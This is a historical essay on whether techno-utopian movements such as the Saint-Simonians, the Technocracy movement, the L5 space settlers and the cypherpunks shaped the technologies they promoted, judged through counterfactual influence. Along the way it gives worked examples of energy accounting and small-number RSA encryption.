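# How earlier techno-utopian movements shaped, or failed to shape, the technologies they championed

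## What counts as a techno-utopian movement, and what counts as shaping a technology

A techno-utopian movement is an organised group that believes a technology can bring about a radically better or ideal society and acts together to make that happen. Such movements formed around canals and railways in nineteenth-century France, engineering in general in the United States of the 1930s, space settlement in the American West of the 1970s, and more recently artificial intelligence. Their members mostly thought they were changing the course of technology, and some probably were. It is hard to tell which, because a movement can predict a technology and publicise it for decades, and the technology can then arrive for unrelated reasons.

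### From a belief to a movement

The historian Howard Segal's *Technological Utopianism in American Culture* (1985) gives the standard description of the belief, at least for the United States. Segal identified twenty-five Americans who published "fundamentally similar visions of the United States as a utopian society" between 1883 and 1933 (quoted in VoegelinView's *On Technological Utopianism*). Their works run from John Macnie's *The Diothas* to Harold Loeb's *Life in a Technocracy*, and the best known is Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward*. All the writers were certain that technical progress would make their vision real. They described a future much like their own world but with more of its good things, partly to criticise the present. Segal thought them more practical and less revolutionary than their European counterparts.

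Segal later argued that a genuine utopia involves perfection and seeks change "in the basic structure of society", and that full-fledged technological utopianism treats technology as an end in itself. In *Technological Utopianism and the Idea of Justice*, the philosopher Martin Sand (2024) doubts that any existing text meets that last condition, and warns that a narrow definition excludes visions which nearly everybody calls utopian. He is more sympathetic to Ruth Levitas's formula, in which a utopia expresses the desire for a better way of living and being. But that formula would also cover the desire for small improvements, such as a shorter commute. "Radically better or ideal" is a compromise that requires change to society as a whole but not perfection.

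A movement needs members, texts that they share, money, and an organisation that can act without its founder. Segal's twenty-five utopian authors were not yet a movement, since they wrote books but did not found communities. Bellamy's readers went further, setting up hundreds of clubs and then a national political party.

The space-settlement enthusiasts of the 1970s had all of these, as W. Patrick McCray's *California Dreamin'* recounts. In 1969 Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist, asked a seminar of his best students whether a planet's surface was the right place for an expanding technological civilisation. He came to think it was not, and spent the next five years working out closed, self-sustaining settlements in open space. A Californian foundation paid for a small meeting at Princeton in May 1974, which the *New York Times* reported on its front page. O'Neill's book *The High Frontier*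 became the common text. In 1977 he started the Space Studies Institute to direct private donations to research. Two of his admirers, Keith Henson and Carolyn Meinel, launched the L5 Society in Tucson, Arizona, named after one of the points in space where gravitational forces balance and a colony could stay in place. The society never had more than about 5,000 members, over two-thirds of them under thirty-five, but it later campaigned against the Moon Treaty, a United Nations agreement on the use of the Moon.

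McCray coined the word *visioneer*, from "visionary" and "engineer", for people like O'Neill who imagine a whole society remade by a technology, do detailed engineering studies, and then try to raise money and persuade the public and policymakers. An armchair futurist does only the first of these. O'Neill estimated that a first colony would cost about $30 billion, compared with about $25 billion for the Apollo programme, but his estimate relied on several optimistic assumptions. Visioneers mostly worked outside the ordinary system of research grants and peer review. Their funding came from wealthy entrepreneurs, private foundations and curious citizens, which gave them freedom but lowered their standing among scientists.

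### Neighbours that are easy to confuse with it

Techno-optimism is the expectation that technology will, on the whole, make life better. An optimist need not picture an ideal society or join a movement. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, is a borderline case. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) finds in it a future where intelligence, energy and abundance reinforce one another until scarcity ends, and where people may spread among the stars, though this future is not meant to be perfect. That vision is utopian enough, but there is little organisation behind it. Oldenburg and Papyshev chose one man's text to represent the "accelerationists", who want AI development freed from restraint, because formal organisations are less common among them.

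Commercial hype uses the same vocabulary as techno-utopian movements, but to sell something or attract investment. Sociologists use the term "expectations" for the projections of a technology's future that promoters build to win attention and money for it. The "smart city" is a mixed case, because remaking the city is a utopian aim but the companies promoting it had equipment to sell. *Shaping the future*, a 2025 review of research on technological visions by Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, cites work on how IBM and Cisco promoted the smart city through a story of urban crisis and technological salvation. One rough test is whether the group would carry on if nobody bought anything. The L5 Society passes this test, unlike a marketing department, but motives can still be mixed. McCray quotes a pro-space entrepreneur who boasted in 1980 that he was going to become a billionaire.

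Technocracy, as a form of government, means rule by technical experts. It need not be utopian. For example, a central bank that leaves interest rates to economists is technocratic in a small way. The American Technocracy movement of the 1930s is harder to classify because it wanted expert rule in order to transform society. *Utopias* (Segal, 2012) treats it as a reform crusade with an implicit utopia, and on that reading it counts as a techno-utopian movement.

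State programmes differ from movements because a government can tax and can order its own officials to build, so it does not depend on volunteers. Atomic power after 1945 is hard to classify because officials themselves made the utopian promises.

A vision that has moved out of a movement and into a society's institutions is called a *sociotechnical imaginary*, a term Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced in 2009 with national science projects in mind. In 2015 Jasanoff defined such imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people think they can reach through advances in science and technology, and that support such advances in turn. Her definition covers companies, professional societies and social movements as well as nations. O'Neill's colonies never met its demanding requirement that a vision be "institutionally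 stabilized". They would count as what Stephen Hilgartner calls a vanguard vision, one that a small elite holds and has yet to spread. A vision can also stall between these two stages. Hendriks and colleagues report that in Sweden, proposals to remove carbon dioxide from the air won over technical experts and some policymakers but not the wider public. Fewer than ten of the 306 papers in their review deal with historical imaginaries, so research on the concept offers little evidence about which visions last.

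### What it means to shape a technology

A movement shapes a technology if it changes whether, when, in what form or under what rules people build it, or who gets to use it. It can do this without bringing about the society it promised. According to one reviewer, Segal concluded that Americans had built the outward features of technological utopias in some places without encouraging the utopian values of selflessness and social cohesion.

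Movements can reach a technology by five routes.

| Kind of influence | How it works | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| People in office | Members take posts with power over money, staff or policy | Decisions that another holder of the post would probably not have made |
| Design | Members build the thing, or write the standards for it | Features that rival designs lacked |
| Law | Members lobby or litigate over a statute, treaty or ruling | A text that passed, failed or changed its wording |
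| Research funding | Members persuade governments or donors to pay for a field | Money that came sooner, or went to different work |
| Public trust | Members' promises alter what people will accept or believe | Support or disappointment that later promoters inherit |

A movement may shape a technology strongly through one route and not at all through the others. Public trust is an unusual route because a movement can affect it by failing, since people remember broken promises.

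It would be simpler to ask whether a movement succeeded. Sociologists have found that question slippery: *The Outcomes of Social Movements* points out that goals are often as vague as "saving the environment", and that factions within one organisation may want different things. A better question fixes on a definite outcome and compares two worlds:

**influence = P(outcome with the movement) − P(outcome without the movement)**

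P is probability, and the difference is the movement's counterfactual influence on that outcome. It ranges from 1, if the movement made certain an outcome that otherwise would never have happened, to −1, if it prevented an outcome that was otherwise certain. Zero means the movement made no difference.

Suppose that a Society for Electric Streets campaigns for thirty years to put electric light in every town. It has 50,000 members, a newsletter and a bestselling novel. Meanwhile, electricity becomes cheaper than gas, and town engineers who have never read the newsletter replace the old lamps as they wear out. By the end, every town has electric light, as the society predicted. If the society raised the chance of this from 0.96 to 0.97, its influence was only 0.01. Now suppose that three of its members sat on the committee that decided whether to hang the cables from poles or bury them. If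 their presence raised the chance of buried cables from 0.2 to 0.7, the society's influence on that outcome was 0.5, though its admirers may overlook it.

Economic historians have applied the same kind of reasoning to technologies. David Edgerton's *The Shock of the Old* (2008) describes Robert Fogel's calculation, which compared American railways with the next best alternative, canals and horse-drawn wagons. Fogel found that railways had raised US economic output in 1890 by less than 5 per cent. Without them, Americans would have reached that year's output in 1891 or 1892. A movement can likewise influence a technology by making it arrive sooner, so the outcome being judged needs a date. For example, a movement might have affected whether electric light was in use by 1900 without affecting whether it was ever adopted.

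Like many historians, Edgerton finds counterfactuals unsatisfactory, but he calls them inescapable because anyone who judges a technology important has already assumed something about the alternatives, usually that there were none. Similarly, anyone who credits a movement with shaping a technology has usually assumed that nobody else would have pushed for it.

Imagining history without a movement requires deciding what to remove. Removing the L5 Society is different from removing everybody's enthusiasm for space. Segal faced a version of this problem in 1986, when he and a reviewer, Stuart Levine, exchanged letters about his book. In the exchange, published as *Communications*, Segal explains that he read the utopian writings as expressions of views that many Americans held at the time. If so, the books are good evidence of what Americans believed but are unlikely to have changed it, because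 the belief would have existed without any one of the twenty-five. The fairest test removes the organisation and its activities but leaves the surrounding opinion in place.

Fogel could put prices on freight, but nobody can measure the two probabilities, because that would require running a country's history more than once. The evidence allows little more precision than "small" or "probably large".

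### Evidence, and two ways it misleads

Archives are the best source. Minutes, letters and successive drafts can show whether the decision-makers had heard of the movement and what other reasons they had. They can also settle a case if they show that officials had decided before the campaign began.

Timing is easier to establish but proves less. It rules out a movement's influence on changes that came before it, but later changes may still have other causes, particularly since movements tend to grow when a technology is already in the news. After O'Neill became a minor celebrity, dozens of pro-space groups sprang up, and by 1980 they claimed some 40,000 members. Public interest in space was partly responsible for that growth, which makes it hard to treat the growth as the cause of the changes that followed.

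Comparing countries is the closest thing to an experiment on whether a movement shaped a technology. If the technology took the same form where no movement existed, the movement probably mattered little. But countries differ in many other ways, and those differences can also affect the outcome. Hendriks and colleagues describe how Britain, Portugal and Singapore each imported an innovation model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Because the countries differed, Britain confined the model to a cluster at Cambridge, Portugal spread it across a national network, and Singapore made it part of a strategy of global alliances.

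Testimony from opponents is also evidence of a movement's influence. A lobbyist who complains that he lost a vote because of a movement has no reason to flatter it, so his word is stronger evidence than a victory notice in the movement's newsletter, though some people exaggerate an enemy's power to rally their own side. Even with such testimony, a single case isn't decisive. Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies past social movements, advises putting little weight on any one historical case and much more on a pattern that recurs across several movements.

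The choice of cases also introduces bias, because historians study famous movements, and movements often become famous because something happened. Social scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable, or picking cases by the result one is trying to explain. According to *Movement Emergence and Success*, this exaggerates how common movements are and hides what makes them emerge, and the remedy would be to compare attempts at mobilisation, including those that failed. Unlike the celebrated movements, most local environmental groups get little press attention and have little effect on their communities. The missing techno-utopian cases are the clubs that met for a few years, printed some newsletters and dissolved.

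The other bias is that techno-utopians wrote many of the sources. McCray describes his visioneers as forming "textual communities", which argued and recruited through newsletters, articles and later e-mail, so historians will find their accounts first. Members also remember their own meetings better than other groups' work on the same problem. Edgerton thinks this has happened on a large scale, and that past boosterism has too often become the history of our material world. He notes that later lists of epoch-making technologies closely resemble claims enthusiasts made before anyone could have checked them. In 1948, one writer was already announcing a fourth industrial revolution, brought about by atomic energy and supersonic flight.

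### Edgerton's objection

This is part of a wider complaint. Edgerton (1999) had argued earlier, in *From innovation to use*, that most historians of technology write about innovation and call it technology. They follow a device through its invention and first years and then stop, though its greatest use typically comes decades later. *The Shock of the Old* instead follows things in use. It holds that the horse contributed more to Nazi conquest than the V2 rocket, and it gives bicycles, corrugated iron and sewing machines the attention that usually goes to spacecraft. Visions fare badly in a history of use, because they cluster around new things, most of which fail, and they hardly change from one invention to the next. Edgerton lists inventions that were expected to bring peace by drawing people together, from railways and steamships through radio and the aeroplane to the internet, and others,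 from the ironclad battleship to the atomic bomb, that were expected to bring it by making war too terrible.

If Edgerton is right, a history of techno-utopian movements starts in the wrong place. It picks out people who talked about the future and then looks for their influence, when maintenance crews, prices and rival devices may have done most to determine a technology's course. This objection is strong against any claim that a vision "led to" a technology. It is weaker against narrower claims about a clause in a treaty or a line in a research budget, which a historian can check without assuming that visions generally determine events. Raven (2026), in *shock therapy for the hype hustle*, an admiring essay on Edgerton's book, concedes another weakness, which is that the book discredits the old history without offering a new one. McCray repeats the historian Eugene Ferguson's warning that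 to ignore enthusiasm is to miss a "central motivating influence in technological development".

Edgerton himself provides evidence for Ferguson. Between the world wars, aircraft designers gave up wood for metal. He attributes the switch to their belief that metal was the material of the future, rather than to metal's superiority. Wooden aircraft, including the British Mosquito of the Second World War, continued to perform well. In the late nineteenth century, engineers similarly chose alternating over direct current because they expected it to prove better in the long run, and that expectation was largely self-fulfilling. In both cases a belief about the future changed what people built, but the believers were already in a position to choose the material or the current, whereas most movements have to gain such a position first.

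## Influence through people in positions of power: Saint-Simonians and Technocrats

The Saint-Simonians in France and, a century later, the Technocracy movement in the United States both wanted engineers and other producers to run society. The Saint-Simonian organisation lasted only a few years, but its former members went on to run railways, banks and ministries. The Technocracy movement never came close to power, although its founder stayed and its members kept meeting in grey suits for decades.

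### The Saint-Simonian doctrine and its engineers

Count Henri de Saint-Simon, who died in 1825, thought France honoured the wrong people. In his best-known parable, he asked readers to suppose that the country suddenly lost its fifty best physicists, its fifty best chemists and so on through the useful professions. He called these "producers" the real flower of French society. His imagined parliament had a chamber of invention with seats for two hundred civil engineers, as Gallice (1994) recounts in *Les ingénieurs saint-simoniens*.

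Prosper Enfantin and Saint-Amand Bazard turned these ideas into a movement in the late 1820s. They took over a newspaper, *Le Globe*, and sent missions to provincial towns. Their slogan was that each person should be placed according to capacity and each capacity rewarded according to its works. They wanted the state to spend less on armies and more on public works, and they promised to improve the lives of the poorest. Finance had a large part in their plans, and *The Saint‐Simonians in Industry and Economic Development* (Eckalbar, 1979) describes their hope for a worldwide economic association under one mammoth bank.

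Gallice counted only engineers in state service who had helped to spread the doctrine and found about fifty, whereas historians have often credited the movement with hundreds. Half of the fifty did little more than read *Le Globe* and pass on its economic ideas. But they included some sixteen of the sixty or seventy working members of the state mining corps, which took the best graduates of the École Polytechnique, the country's leading engineering school. Most were between twenty-five and thirty, and almost no senior official joined them. Many were also bored. The corps first posted Jean Reynaud, one of the ablest, to Corsica, where he found no mines or quarries to inspect.

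Michel Chevalier, a mining engineer who edited *Le Globe*, published the movement's most ambitious plan in early 1832, when he was twenty-six. His *Système de la Méditerranée* would have joined the ports of the Mediterranean to one another and to Europe's capitals by steamship, canal and more than 60,000 kilometres of railway. According to Drolet's *Michel Chevalier* (2018), he reasoned that faster transport would increase trade, and trade would make poor regions productive. As people became better off, they would lose their ignorance and prejudice, and nations in constant contact would form bonds too strong for war. The Mediterranean, which had been a battlefield for thirty centuries, would become "the matrimonial bed of the East and the West".

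The movement fell apart the same year. Enfantin turned it into a church with himself at its head, and most of the engineers left. One of them, Baudin, had already written to Chevalier that he was a Saint-Simonian "minus the faith". Another, Étienne Capella, complained that the leaders shouted and dreamed instead of working, and Enfantin replied that he now thought only of making the family loved, admired and glorified. The government prosecuted the leaders for offences against public morality, chiefly over their views on marriage and free love. In August 1832 a court sentenced Enfantin and Chevalier to a year in prison.

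Chevalier broke with Enfantin in May 1833 and left prison early. The mining corps took him back at his old rank, and within months he set off for the United States to study its industry and transport. Legrand, who ran the state's roads and bridges administration, also forgave the other engineers, treating the affair as a youthful mistake.

### What former members did with their positions

Nearly two-thirds of Gallice's engineers later helped to plan or run a railway. This is weaker evidence of Saint-Simonian influence than it seems, because railway companies hired many state engineers in those decades, whatever their beliefs.

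The brothers Émile and Isaac Pereire are better evidence. They knew Saint-Simon personally and helped work out the doctrine. Émile obtained the charter for a railway from Paris to Saint-Germain in 1835, according to the National Gallery of Art, and the line opened two years later. Several former Saint-Simonians designed it. Davies, in *Emile and Isaac Pereire*, calls it the first passenger line in France and describes the brothers' later railways in Italy, Switzerland, Spain and Austria-Hungary. In 1852 they founded the Crédit Mobilier, a bank that invested middle-class savings in railways and other large companies. They set up similar banks in half a dozen countries.

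Enfantin was less successful. In 1833 he led about eighty followers to Egypt to dig a canal through the isthmus of Suez, but only four state engineers went with him, and he could not persuade the Egyptian authorities. He tried again in 1846 with a study company made up of French, British and Austrian groups. Paulin Talabot, a former Saint-Simonian, led the French engineers, but he was also running railways. In a November 1847 letter published by the Technisches Museum Wien, Enfantin told the Austrian engineer Alois Negrelli that Talabot could not leave his companies to go to Egypt. Robert Stephenson, who led the British group, preferred a railway to a canal.

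Ferdinand de Lesseps, a retired French diplomat, then took the project from them. Said Pasha, the new viceroy of Egypt, invited him to visit. According to Grace's Guide, he landed at Alexandria on 7 November 1854 and had a signed concession by the 30th. The study company had spent eight years on the canal without getting one. Its work was still of some use, since Lesseps's company built the canal to Negrelli's plans, according to the Rothschild Archive's *Construction of the Suez Canal*.

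Two of the movement's mining engineers rose high in the state. Jean-Martial Bineau became minister of public works in 1849 and minister of finance in 1852. Chevalier became professor of political economy at the Collège de France in 1840 and later joined the Council of State of Napoleon III, who had taken power in a coup in 1851. Drolet calls him the mastermind of the 1860 treaty that lowered tariffs between France and Britain. But the emperor had himself admired Britain's tariff reforms while living there in exile, and he assigned Chevalier the secret negotiations, according to the NBER's *The French (Trade) Revolution of 1860* (2019). France's leading industrialists opposed any such reform. Without Chevalier, Napoleon III would probably still have wanted a treaty, but he might have got it later or on other terms, because few other Frenchmen combined a seat in government with a reputation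 among free traders abroad.

### Would France have built the railways anyway?

France would almost certainly have built railways without the Saint-Simonians, since Britain built its own earlier with no Saint-Simonian movement to speak of. The movement's influence on whether France got railways was therefore close to zero. Borutta (2023), in *Canals & Clans*, writes that Chevalier's vision was "largely realized" within a few decades, but that doesn't show that his vision caused the outcome.

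The British comparison is less useful for judging what kind of railways France would have had without the Saint-Simonians. In Britain private companies promoted the lines and the state did little to coordinate them. *Early British Railway System/Casson Counterfactual* (*Essays in Economic & Business History*, 2016) calls the result "admittedly wasteful", but disputes the economist Mark Casson's claim that Britain could have avoided most of the waste by keeping up the state planning it tried for about a year from mid-1844. The article argues that more government involvement would probably have made the network worse. French governments planned much more, but such planning predates the Saint-Simonian movement. *French engineers and social thought, 18–20th centuries* (Picon, 2007) shows that state engineers had been drawing up plans for the whole kingdom since the eighteenth century. A national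 canal programme dates from 1821 and 1822.

Railway routes are also weak evidence of Saint-Simonian influence. Chevalier campaigned in the 1830s for a direct railway from Paris to Marseille and for a new port there with modern docks, and both were built in the 1840s and 1850s. But planners who weren't Saint-Simonians would also have connected Paris to France's main Mediterranean port. Saint-Simonian thinking about networks had more influence on Talabot's joint management of the railway, the dock company and steamships than on the line itself.

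There is a stronger case that the Saint-Simonians affected the timing of the railways. Their engineers and the Pereires may have brought the first lines forward by a few years. The typical French state engineer of the period had learned to build masonry bridges and had "cultural difficulties in accepting both private initiatives and new technologies", according to *Eisenbahn/Kultur* (2004), a volume on railways and culture. The Saint-Simonian engineers, by contrast, were enthusiastic about railways. They shared their colleagues' distrust of private competition and wanted the state to run all public works, but Gallice notes that they thought society was not ready for this and proposed subsidised companies as a compromise.

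Their largest effect was probably on finance, though others were also changing how companies were funded. Jacques Laffitte had founded a bank for long-term lending to companies in 1836, and it lasted until 1848. Stoskopf (2002), in *From the private bank to the joint-stock bank*, places the Crédit Mobilier within a wider banking revolution that began in 1848. Established bankers helped launch the Crédit Mobilier, and one of them, Benoît Fould, was its first chairman. The Pereires worked faster and on a larger scale, and were willing to copy the model abroad. Eckalbar concludes that they had a "measurable influence" on Europe's economic development. Without them, French industry would probably have found similar finance somewhat later and from more cautious people.

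### What became of the social programme

The Saint-Simonians expected the ports and railways to bring peace and lift up the poor. Governments in Cairo, Istanbul and Tunis borrowed heavily for modern infrastructure, and in the 1870s all three went bankrupt and had to accept foreign control of their debts. Tunisia then became a French protectorate and Egypt in effect a British one. In France, the Crédit Mobilier failed in 1867, and many small shareholders lost their savings. The Bank of France agreed to help only if the Pereires resigned and put up ten million francs of their own as a guarantee.

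Drolet traces the failure to the idea of capacity. If people's capacities differ and each person has to develop his own, then poverty becomes largely the fault of the poor, and the most capable have a right to rule. Chevalier used this reasoning to support the coup of 1851. He also extended it to whole peoples, arguing that those who did not use their resources productively forfeited them, and he backed the French invasion of Mexico in 1862. He kept some of his earlier beliefs, and in 1870 he was the only French senator to vote against war with Prussia, but his vote did not prevent the war.

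A simpler explanation is that the engineers had always cared more about the railways. Baudin wanted the economics without the religion, and so did most of those who left in 1832. The state then gave posts to people who had left the sect. By the time former Saint-Simonians held power, the members who most wanted to remake marriage, religion and class had changed their minds or gone to Egypt.

### Technocracy in New York

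The economist Friedrich von Hayek saw the Saint-Simonians as the ancestors of modern technocracy. Picon thinks this goes too far, because technical experts in the Saint-Simonians' ideal society would have answered to spiritual leaders. The Americans who took up the word *technocracy*, which a Californian engineer coined in 1919, wanted engineers in charge, with no spiritual leaders above them.

Howard Scott founded the Technical Alliance in New York at the end of 1919. Its members, mostly scientists and engineers, began a survey of all the energy North America used, but the group broke up in 1921 before finishing it. At the time, the economist Thorstein Veblen was arguing that technicians should take control of industry from businessmen. Few people paid attention to Scott until the Depression, when millions of Americans were out of work and many factories were idle. In 1932 he and Walter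 Rautenstrauch, an engineering professor, formed a Committee on Technocracy at Columbia University and resumed the survey. One of Scott's allies was M. King Hubbert, a young geophysicist who later became famous for predicting a peak in American oil production.

The *New York Times* reported on the group on 16 June 1932, and for the next seven months Technocracy was a craze. Newspapers put it on their front pages, magazines gave it more features than they gave Franklin Roosevelt, and study groups formed across the United States and Canada. The American Engineering Council accused the technocrats of using questionable data. On 13 January 1933 Scott tried to answer his critics in a national radio broadcast, but it went badly, and the press turned to ridicule. The committee split that month. One faction, under the writer Harold Loeb, collapsed in 1936. Scott and Hubbert founded the other, Technocracy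 Incorporated, whose officers wore identical grey clothes and whose members saluted Scott in public.

### How energy accounting would have worked

The technocrats blamed the Depression on prices. Factories could make plenty of goods, but people without wages could not buy them. Scott reasoned that making anything takes energy. He concluded that a society could measure and share out its goods in units of energy and do without money.

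An invented country of 100 million people shows how the scheme worked. Over one accounting period its engineers expect to obtain 1,200 billion units of energy from coal, oil and falling water. They set aside 200 billion to build and maintain power stations, factories and railways. The rest is for consumption, in equal shares:

**(1,200 billion − 200 billion) ÷ 100 million = 10,000 units each**

Everybody receives a booklet of certificates worth 10,000 units, including the young, the unemployed and the retired (the technocrats intended people to retire at forty-five). A pair of shoes costs the energy it took to make and deliver, say 20 units. The shop cancels 20 units' worth of certificates and keeps nothing. Each certificate carries its owner's details, so nobody can sell it or give it away. Somebody who has spent only 7,000 units when the period ends loses the other 3,000 and receives a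 new 10,000.

Nobody in this country can hoard money or live by lending it. Total purchasing power always equals the energy set aside for consumption, so a slump like that of the 1930s, when warehouses were full but people had no money to spend, should be impossible. The engineers can also use the cancelled certificates, which form a complete record of what people took, to plan the next period's production.

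An energy price reflects the energy used to make a thing, not how many people want it. If 1,000 people want 100 concert seats priced at 5 units each, somebody has to turn 900 away by queue, lottery or favour. People who cannot save could not buy a house priced at 50,000 units, so the authorities would have to build houses and decide who lived in them. Equal shares also give nobody a material reason to do the dirty or difficult jobs.

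A more ambitious board of engineers might set aside 400 billion units for new plant instead of 200 billion, which would cut everyone's share to 8,000. People would give up some comfort now for more later, and no instrument can measure whether that is the right choice. Elected governments settle such matters by argument and votes, but Technocracy Incorporated promised in 1938 that there would be "no place for Politics or Politicians".

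The technocrats also did not explain how North America would get from money to certificates. They stayed out of party politics and waited for the price system to collapse by itself, which they first predicted for 1937 and then for some time before 1940. Membership fell steadily after 1948.

### Did office and capital make the difference?

The obvious explanation for the contrast is that the Saint-Simonians had posts and money and the technocrats had neither. The careers of two Saint-Simonians support this. Enfantin and Chevalier had edited the same doctrine and been held in the same prison, but Chevalier returned to a state career and negotiated a treaty, whereas Enfantin spent two decades trying to get a canal started. Twentieth-century France also supports it. Picon describes how engineers with technocratic ideals ran powerful state bodies in the early years of the Fifth Republic, founded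 in 1958, and used them to launch a nuclear programme and plan new towns. People who control the posts and the money themselves, as the Pereires did and as some members of utopian circles now do at AI companies, can act on a vision without first persuading a government.

Still, this explanation is incomplete. Enfantin's study company had engineers and backers, but it lost the Suez Canal project to a man whose main advantage was his friendship with the viceroy. Positions of power also depend on whoever grants them. In the Soviet Union of the 1920s, engineers with technocratic ideas held senior jobs in industry, until Stalin's government executed one of their leaders, Peter Palchinsky, in 1929 and put others on trial.

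It is also unclear whether the movement put the Saint-Simonians into office. They were already among the top graduates of the best schools, and many would have had distinguished careers without it. The movement mainly gave them a shared set of projects and friends who could finance those projects.

The two groups also asked for different things. The Pereires wanted railway charters and permission to open a bank, which the French state could grant without changing its constitution, and which Napoleon III had his own reasons to grant. Scott wanted Americans to give up money and elected government, which he could not have achieved from a seat in Roosevelt's cabinet. Some historians think the New Deal, Roosevelt's programme of reform, took away Technocracy's audience by offering relief with less upheaval. William Akin, who wrote a history of the movement, disagrees and blames the movement's failure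 to work out a practical theory of political change. Both explanations could be true, and both suggest that Scott lacked more than a position in government.

### Did technocracy damage belief in progress?

A movement that fails to get its way may still harm the causes it supports. Jason Crawford argues in *How technocracy made us doubt progress* that technocracy harmed the idea of progress in this way. Crawford founded the Roots of Progress Institute, which campaigns to revive that idea. In his account, leaders after the world wars told the public that experts needed to control progress, and when people came to resent that control, they rejected progress too. By the late 1960s, critics such as Lewis Mumford were attacking science, industry and government as a single "megamachine".

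Crawford defines technocracy as rule by a technical elite, and counts factory time-and-motion studies, the dams of the Tennessee Valley, Robert Moses's rebuilding of New York and the federal regulatory agencies as examples. Very little of the account concerns Howard Scott, and Technocracy Incorporated gets only part of a paragraph. By the 1960s it was a small group that most Americans had forgotten, so it can hardly have caused a public backlash.

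The broader claim is more plausible, but Crawford's own evidence makes it hard to isolate. He cites polls in which trust in government fell from 77 per cent in 1964 to 36 per cent a decade later. The first figure came after thirty years of large federal projects, so expert rule had not by itself destroyed trust. The fall coincided with the Vietnam War and the Watergate scandal, both of which he mentions, and pollution was giving people direct reasons to doubt industry. People could also distrust the government and still believe in technology.

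France is a useful check because it had neither Watergate nor an American-style collapse in trust over Vietnam. Picon finds that technocratic ideals there also peaked in the early 1960s, then declined as the generation of 1968 refused to accept whatever state engineers planned in the public's name. This fits Crawford's view that people resented control from above, but it does not show that they gave up on progress. Crawford also describes Americans of the period who kept the technology but objected to its scale. Stewart Brand's *Whole Earth Catalog* promoted tools for small, self-sufficient communities, and the energy writer Amory Lovins wanted many small generators instead of a few large power stations.

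## Influence through design: encryption and free software

Some programmers took up Stewart Brand's belief in tools for individuals. *Cypherpunk* (Ramiro and de Queiroz, 2022) cites the political scientist Thomas Rid, who found Brand's faith in computers among the cypherpunks, a loose group that formed in California in 1992 to spread encryption. The free software movement, which began in Massachusetts in 1983, wanted everyone to be free to read, change and share the programs they used. Both groups tried to build their values into the technology, so that people would benefit without having to share those values.

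Design can constrain people without their agreement or police enforcement, as a speed bump slows drivers who think the speed limit is foolish. Eric Hughes claimed a similar advantage for software in *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* in March 1993. "Cypherpunks write code," he wrote, and he said they did not much care whether others approved, because nobody could shut down a program that had spread widely enough. Two years earlier, John Gilmore (1991) had called in *The Private and Open Society* for privacy guaranteed "with physics and mathematics, not with laws". Gilmore, a programmer who helped to start the cypherpunks, assumed that criminals would run the government at least part of the time. He thought a law protecting personal records would be worthless under such a government, so he wanted systems that never collected the records.

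Encryption can hide what a message says, but the service that carries the message can still see who wrote to whom, and can refuse to deliver it. This suggests that influence through design is generally limited to one layer of a system. Power can concentrate again at the layer above, with whoever runs the service through which people use the tool.

### How public-key encryption works

Encryption scrambles a message using a value called a key. Until the 1970s the sender and receiver needed the same secret key, so they had to meet or trust a courier to share it before they could write in secret. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) recounts how Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way to avoid this in 1976. Each person would have a public key, which anyone could use to scramble a message, and a related private key, which was the only way to unscramble it.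 A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) produced a working system, called RSA after their initials.

Small numbers are enough to show how RSA works. Alice picks two prime numbers, 5 and 11, and multiplies them to get 55. She publishes 55 together with a second number, 3. Bob wants to send her the number 7. He raises 7 to the power 3, divides by 55 and sends the remainder:

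**7³ = 343 = 6 × 55 + 13, so Bob sends 13**

To find her private key, Alice subtracts 1 from each of her primes, 5 and 11, and multiplies the results (4 × 10 = 40). She then looks for a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when she multiplies it by 3 and divides by 40. She can use 27, because 3 × 27 = 81. To decrypt 13, she raises it to the power 27 and divides by 55, which leaves a remainder of 7. An eavesdropper knows 55, 3 and 13, but has to find 5 and 11 before he can work out 27.

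55 is easy to factor, but real keys use primes hundreds of digits long, and no published method can recover them from their product in a practical amount of time. Alice can also sign a message with her private key, and anyone with her public key can check the signature.

### The crypto-anarchist prediction

In *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, the electronic engineer Timothy May (1992) drew much larger conclusions from this mathematics. He wrote the manifesto in mid-1988 and read it aloud at the cypherpunks' founding meeting in September 1992. Governments tax and regulate people by observing what they buy, sell and sign. If people could trade over networks under false names, with encryption hiding the contents and relays hiding the route, governments would have nothing to observe. May compared the effect to that of printing on the medieval guilds. He accepted that criminals would benefit,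 and expected "abhorrent markets for assassinations and extortion". He thought faster computers would make the change "essentially unstoppable" within ten years. In November 1993 he wrote that some people expected the power of the state to decline, "perhaps even collapse fairly abruptly".

Not all cypherpunks were anarchists. The nearly one thousand subscribers to their mailing list ranged from anarcho-capitalists to socialists. Hughes wrote that privacy would spread only as part of a social contract. Gilmore admitted that somebody would still have to pay for government and that he did not know how.

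May's prediction was wrong. Governments in rich countries collect at least as large a share of national income in tax as they did in 1988. Encryption can hide messages, but most people are paid by employers that governments can locate, and live in houses that tax inspectors can see.

### PGP

Philip Zimmermann, a software engineer in Colorado, had a narrower aim. In January 1991 Senator Joe Biden added a non-binding clause to an anti-terrorism bill that called for communications systems to let the government read messages when the law allowed it. Zimmermann, who was already working on an encryption program, hurried to finish it. "We knew we had to change the facts on the ground," he recalls in Brookings' *How Joe Biden accidentally helped us all e-mail in private*. In June he released the program for free as Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, which gave anyone with a personal computer public-key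 encryption for e-mail and files.

In *Why I Wrote PGP*, Zimmermann compares ordinary e-mail to postcards. An envelope would look suspicious if only a few people used envelopes, so he wanted everybody to encrypt their e-mail. He also reasoned that the government would find it harder to ban encryption once many people relied on it.

James Bidzos, whose company RSA Data Security controlled the patents on the method, had refused Zimmermann a free licence. *Cypher Wars*, a 1994 article in *Wired*, describes how he pressed online services and universities to remove the program but failed to contain it. The Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for three years because copies had reached foreigners, which might have counted as illegal arms exports. It dropped the case in early 1996. In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2021) thinks the investigation made PGP more popular. He also reports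 that a retired official of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency, told him the NSA had worried especially about the published source code, because it would teach many other people to write such software.

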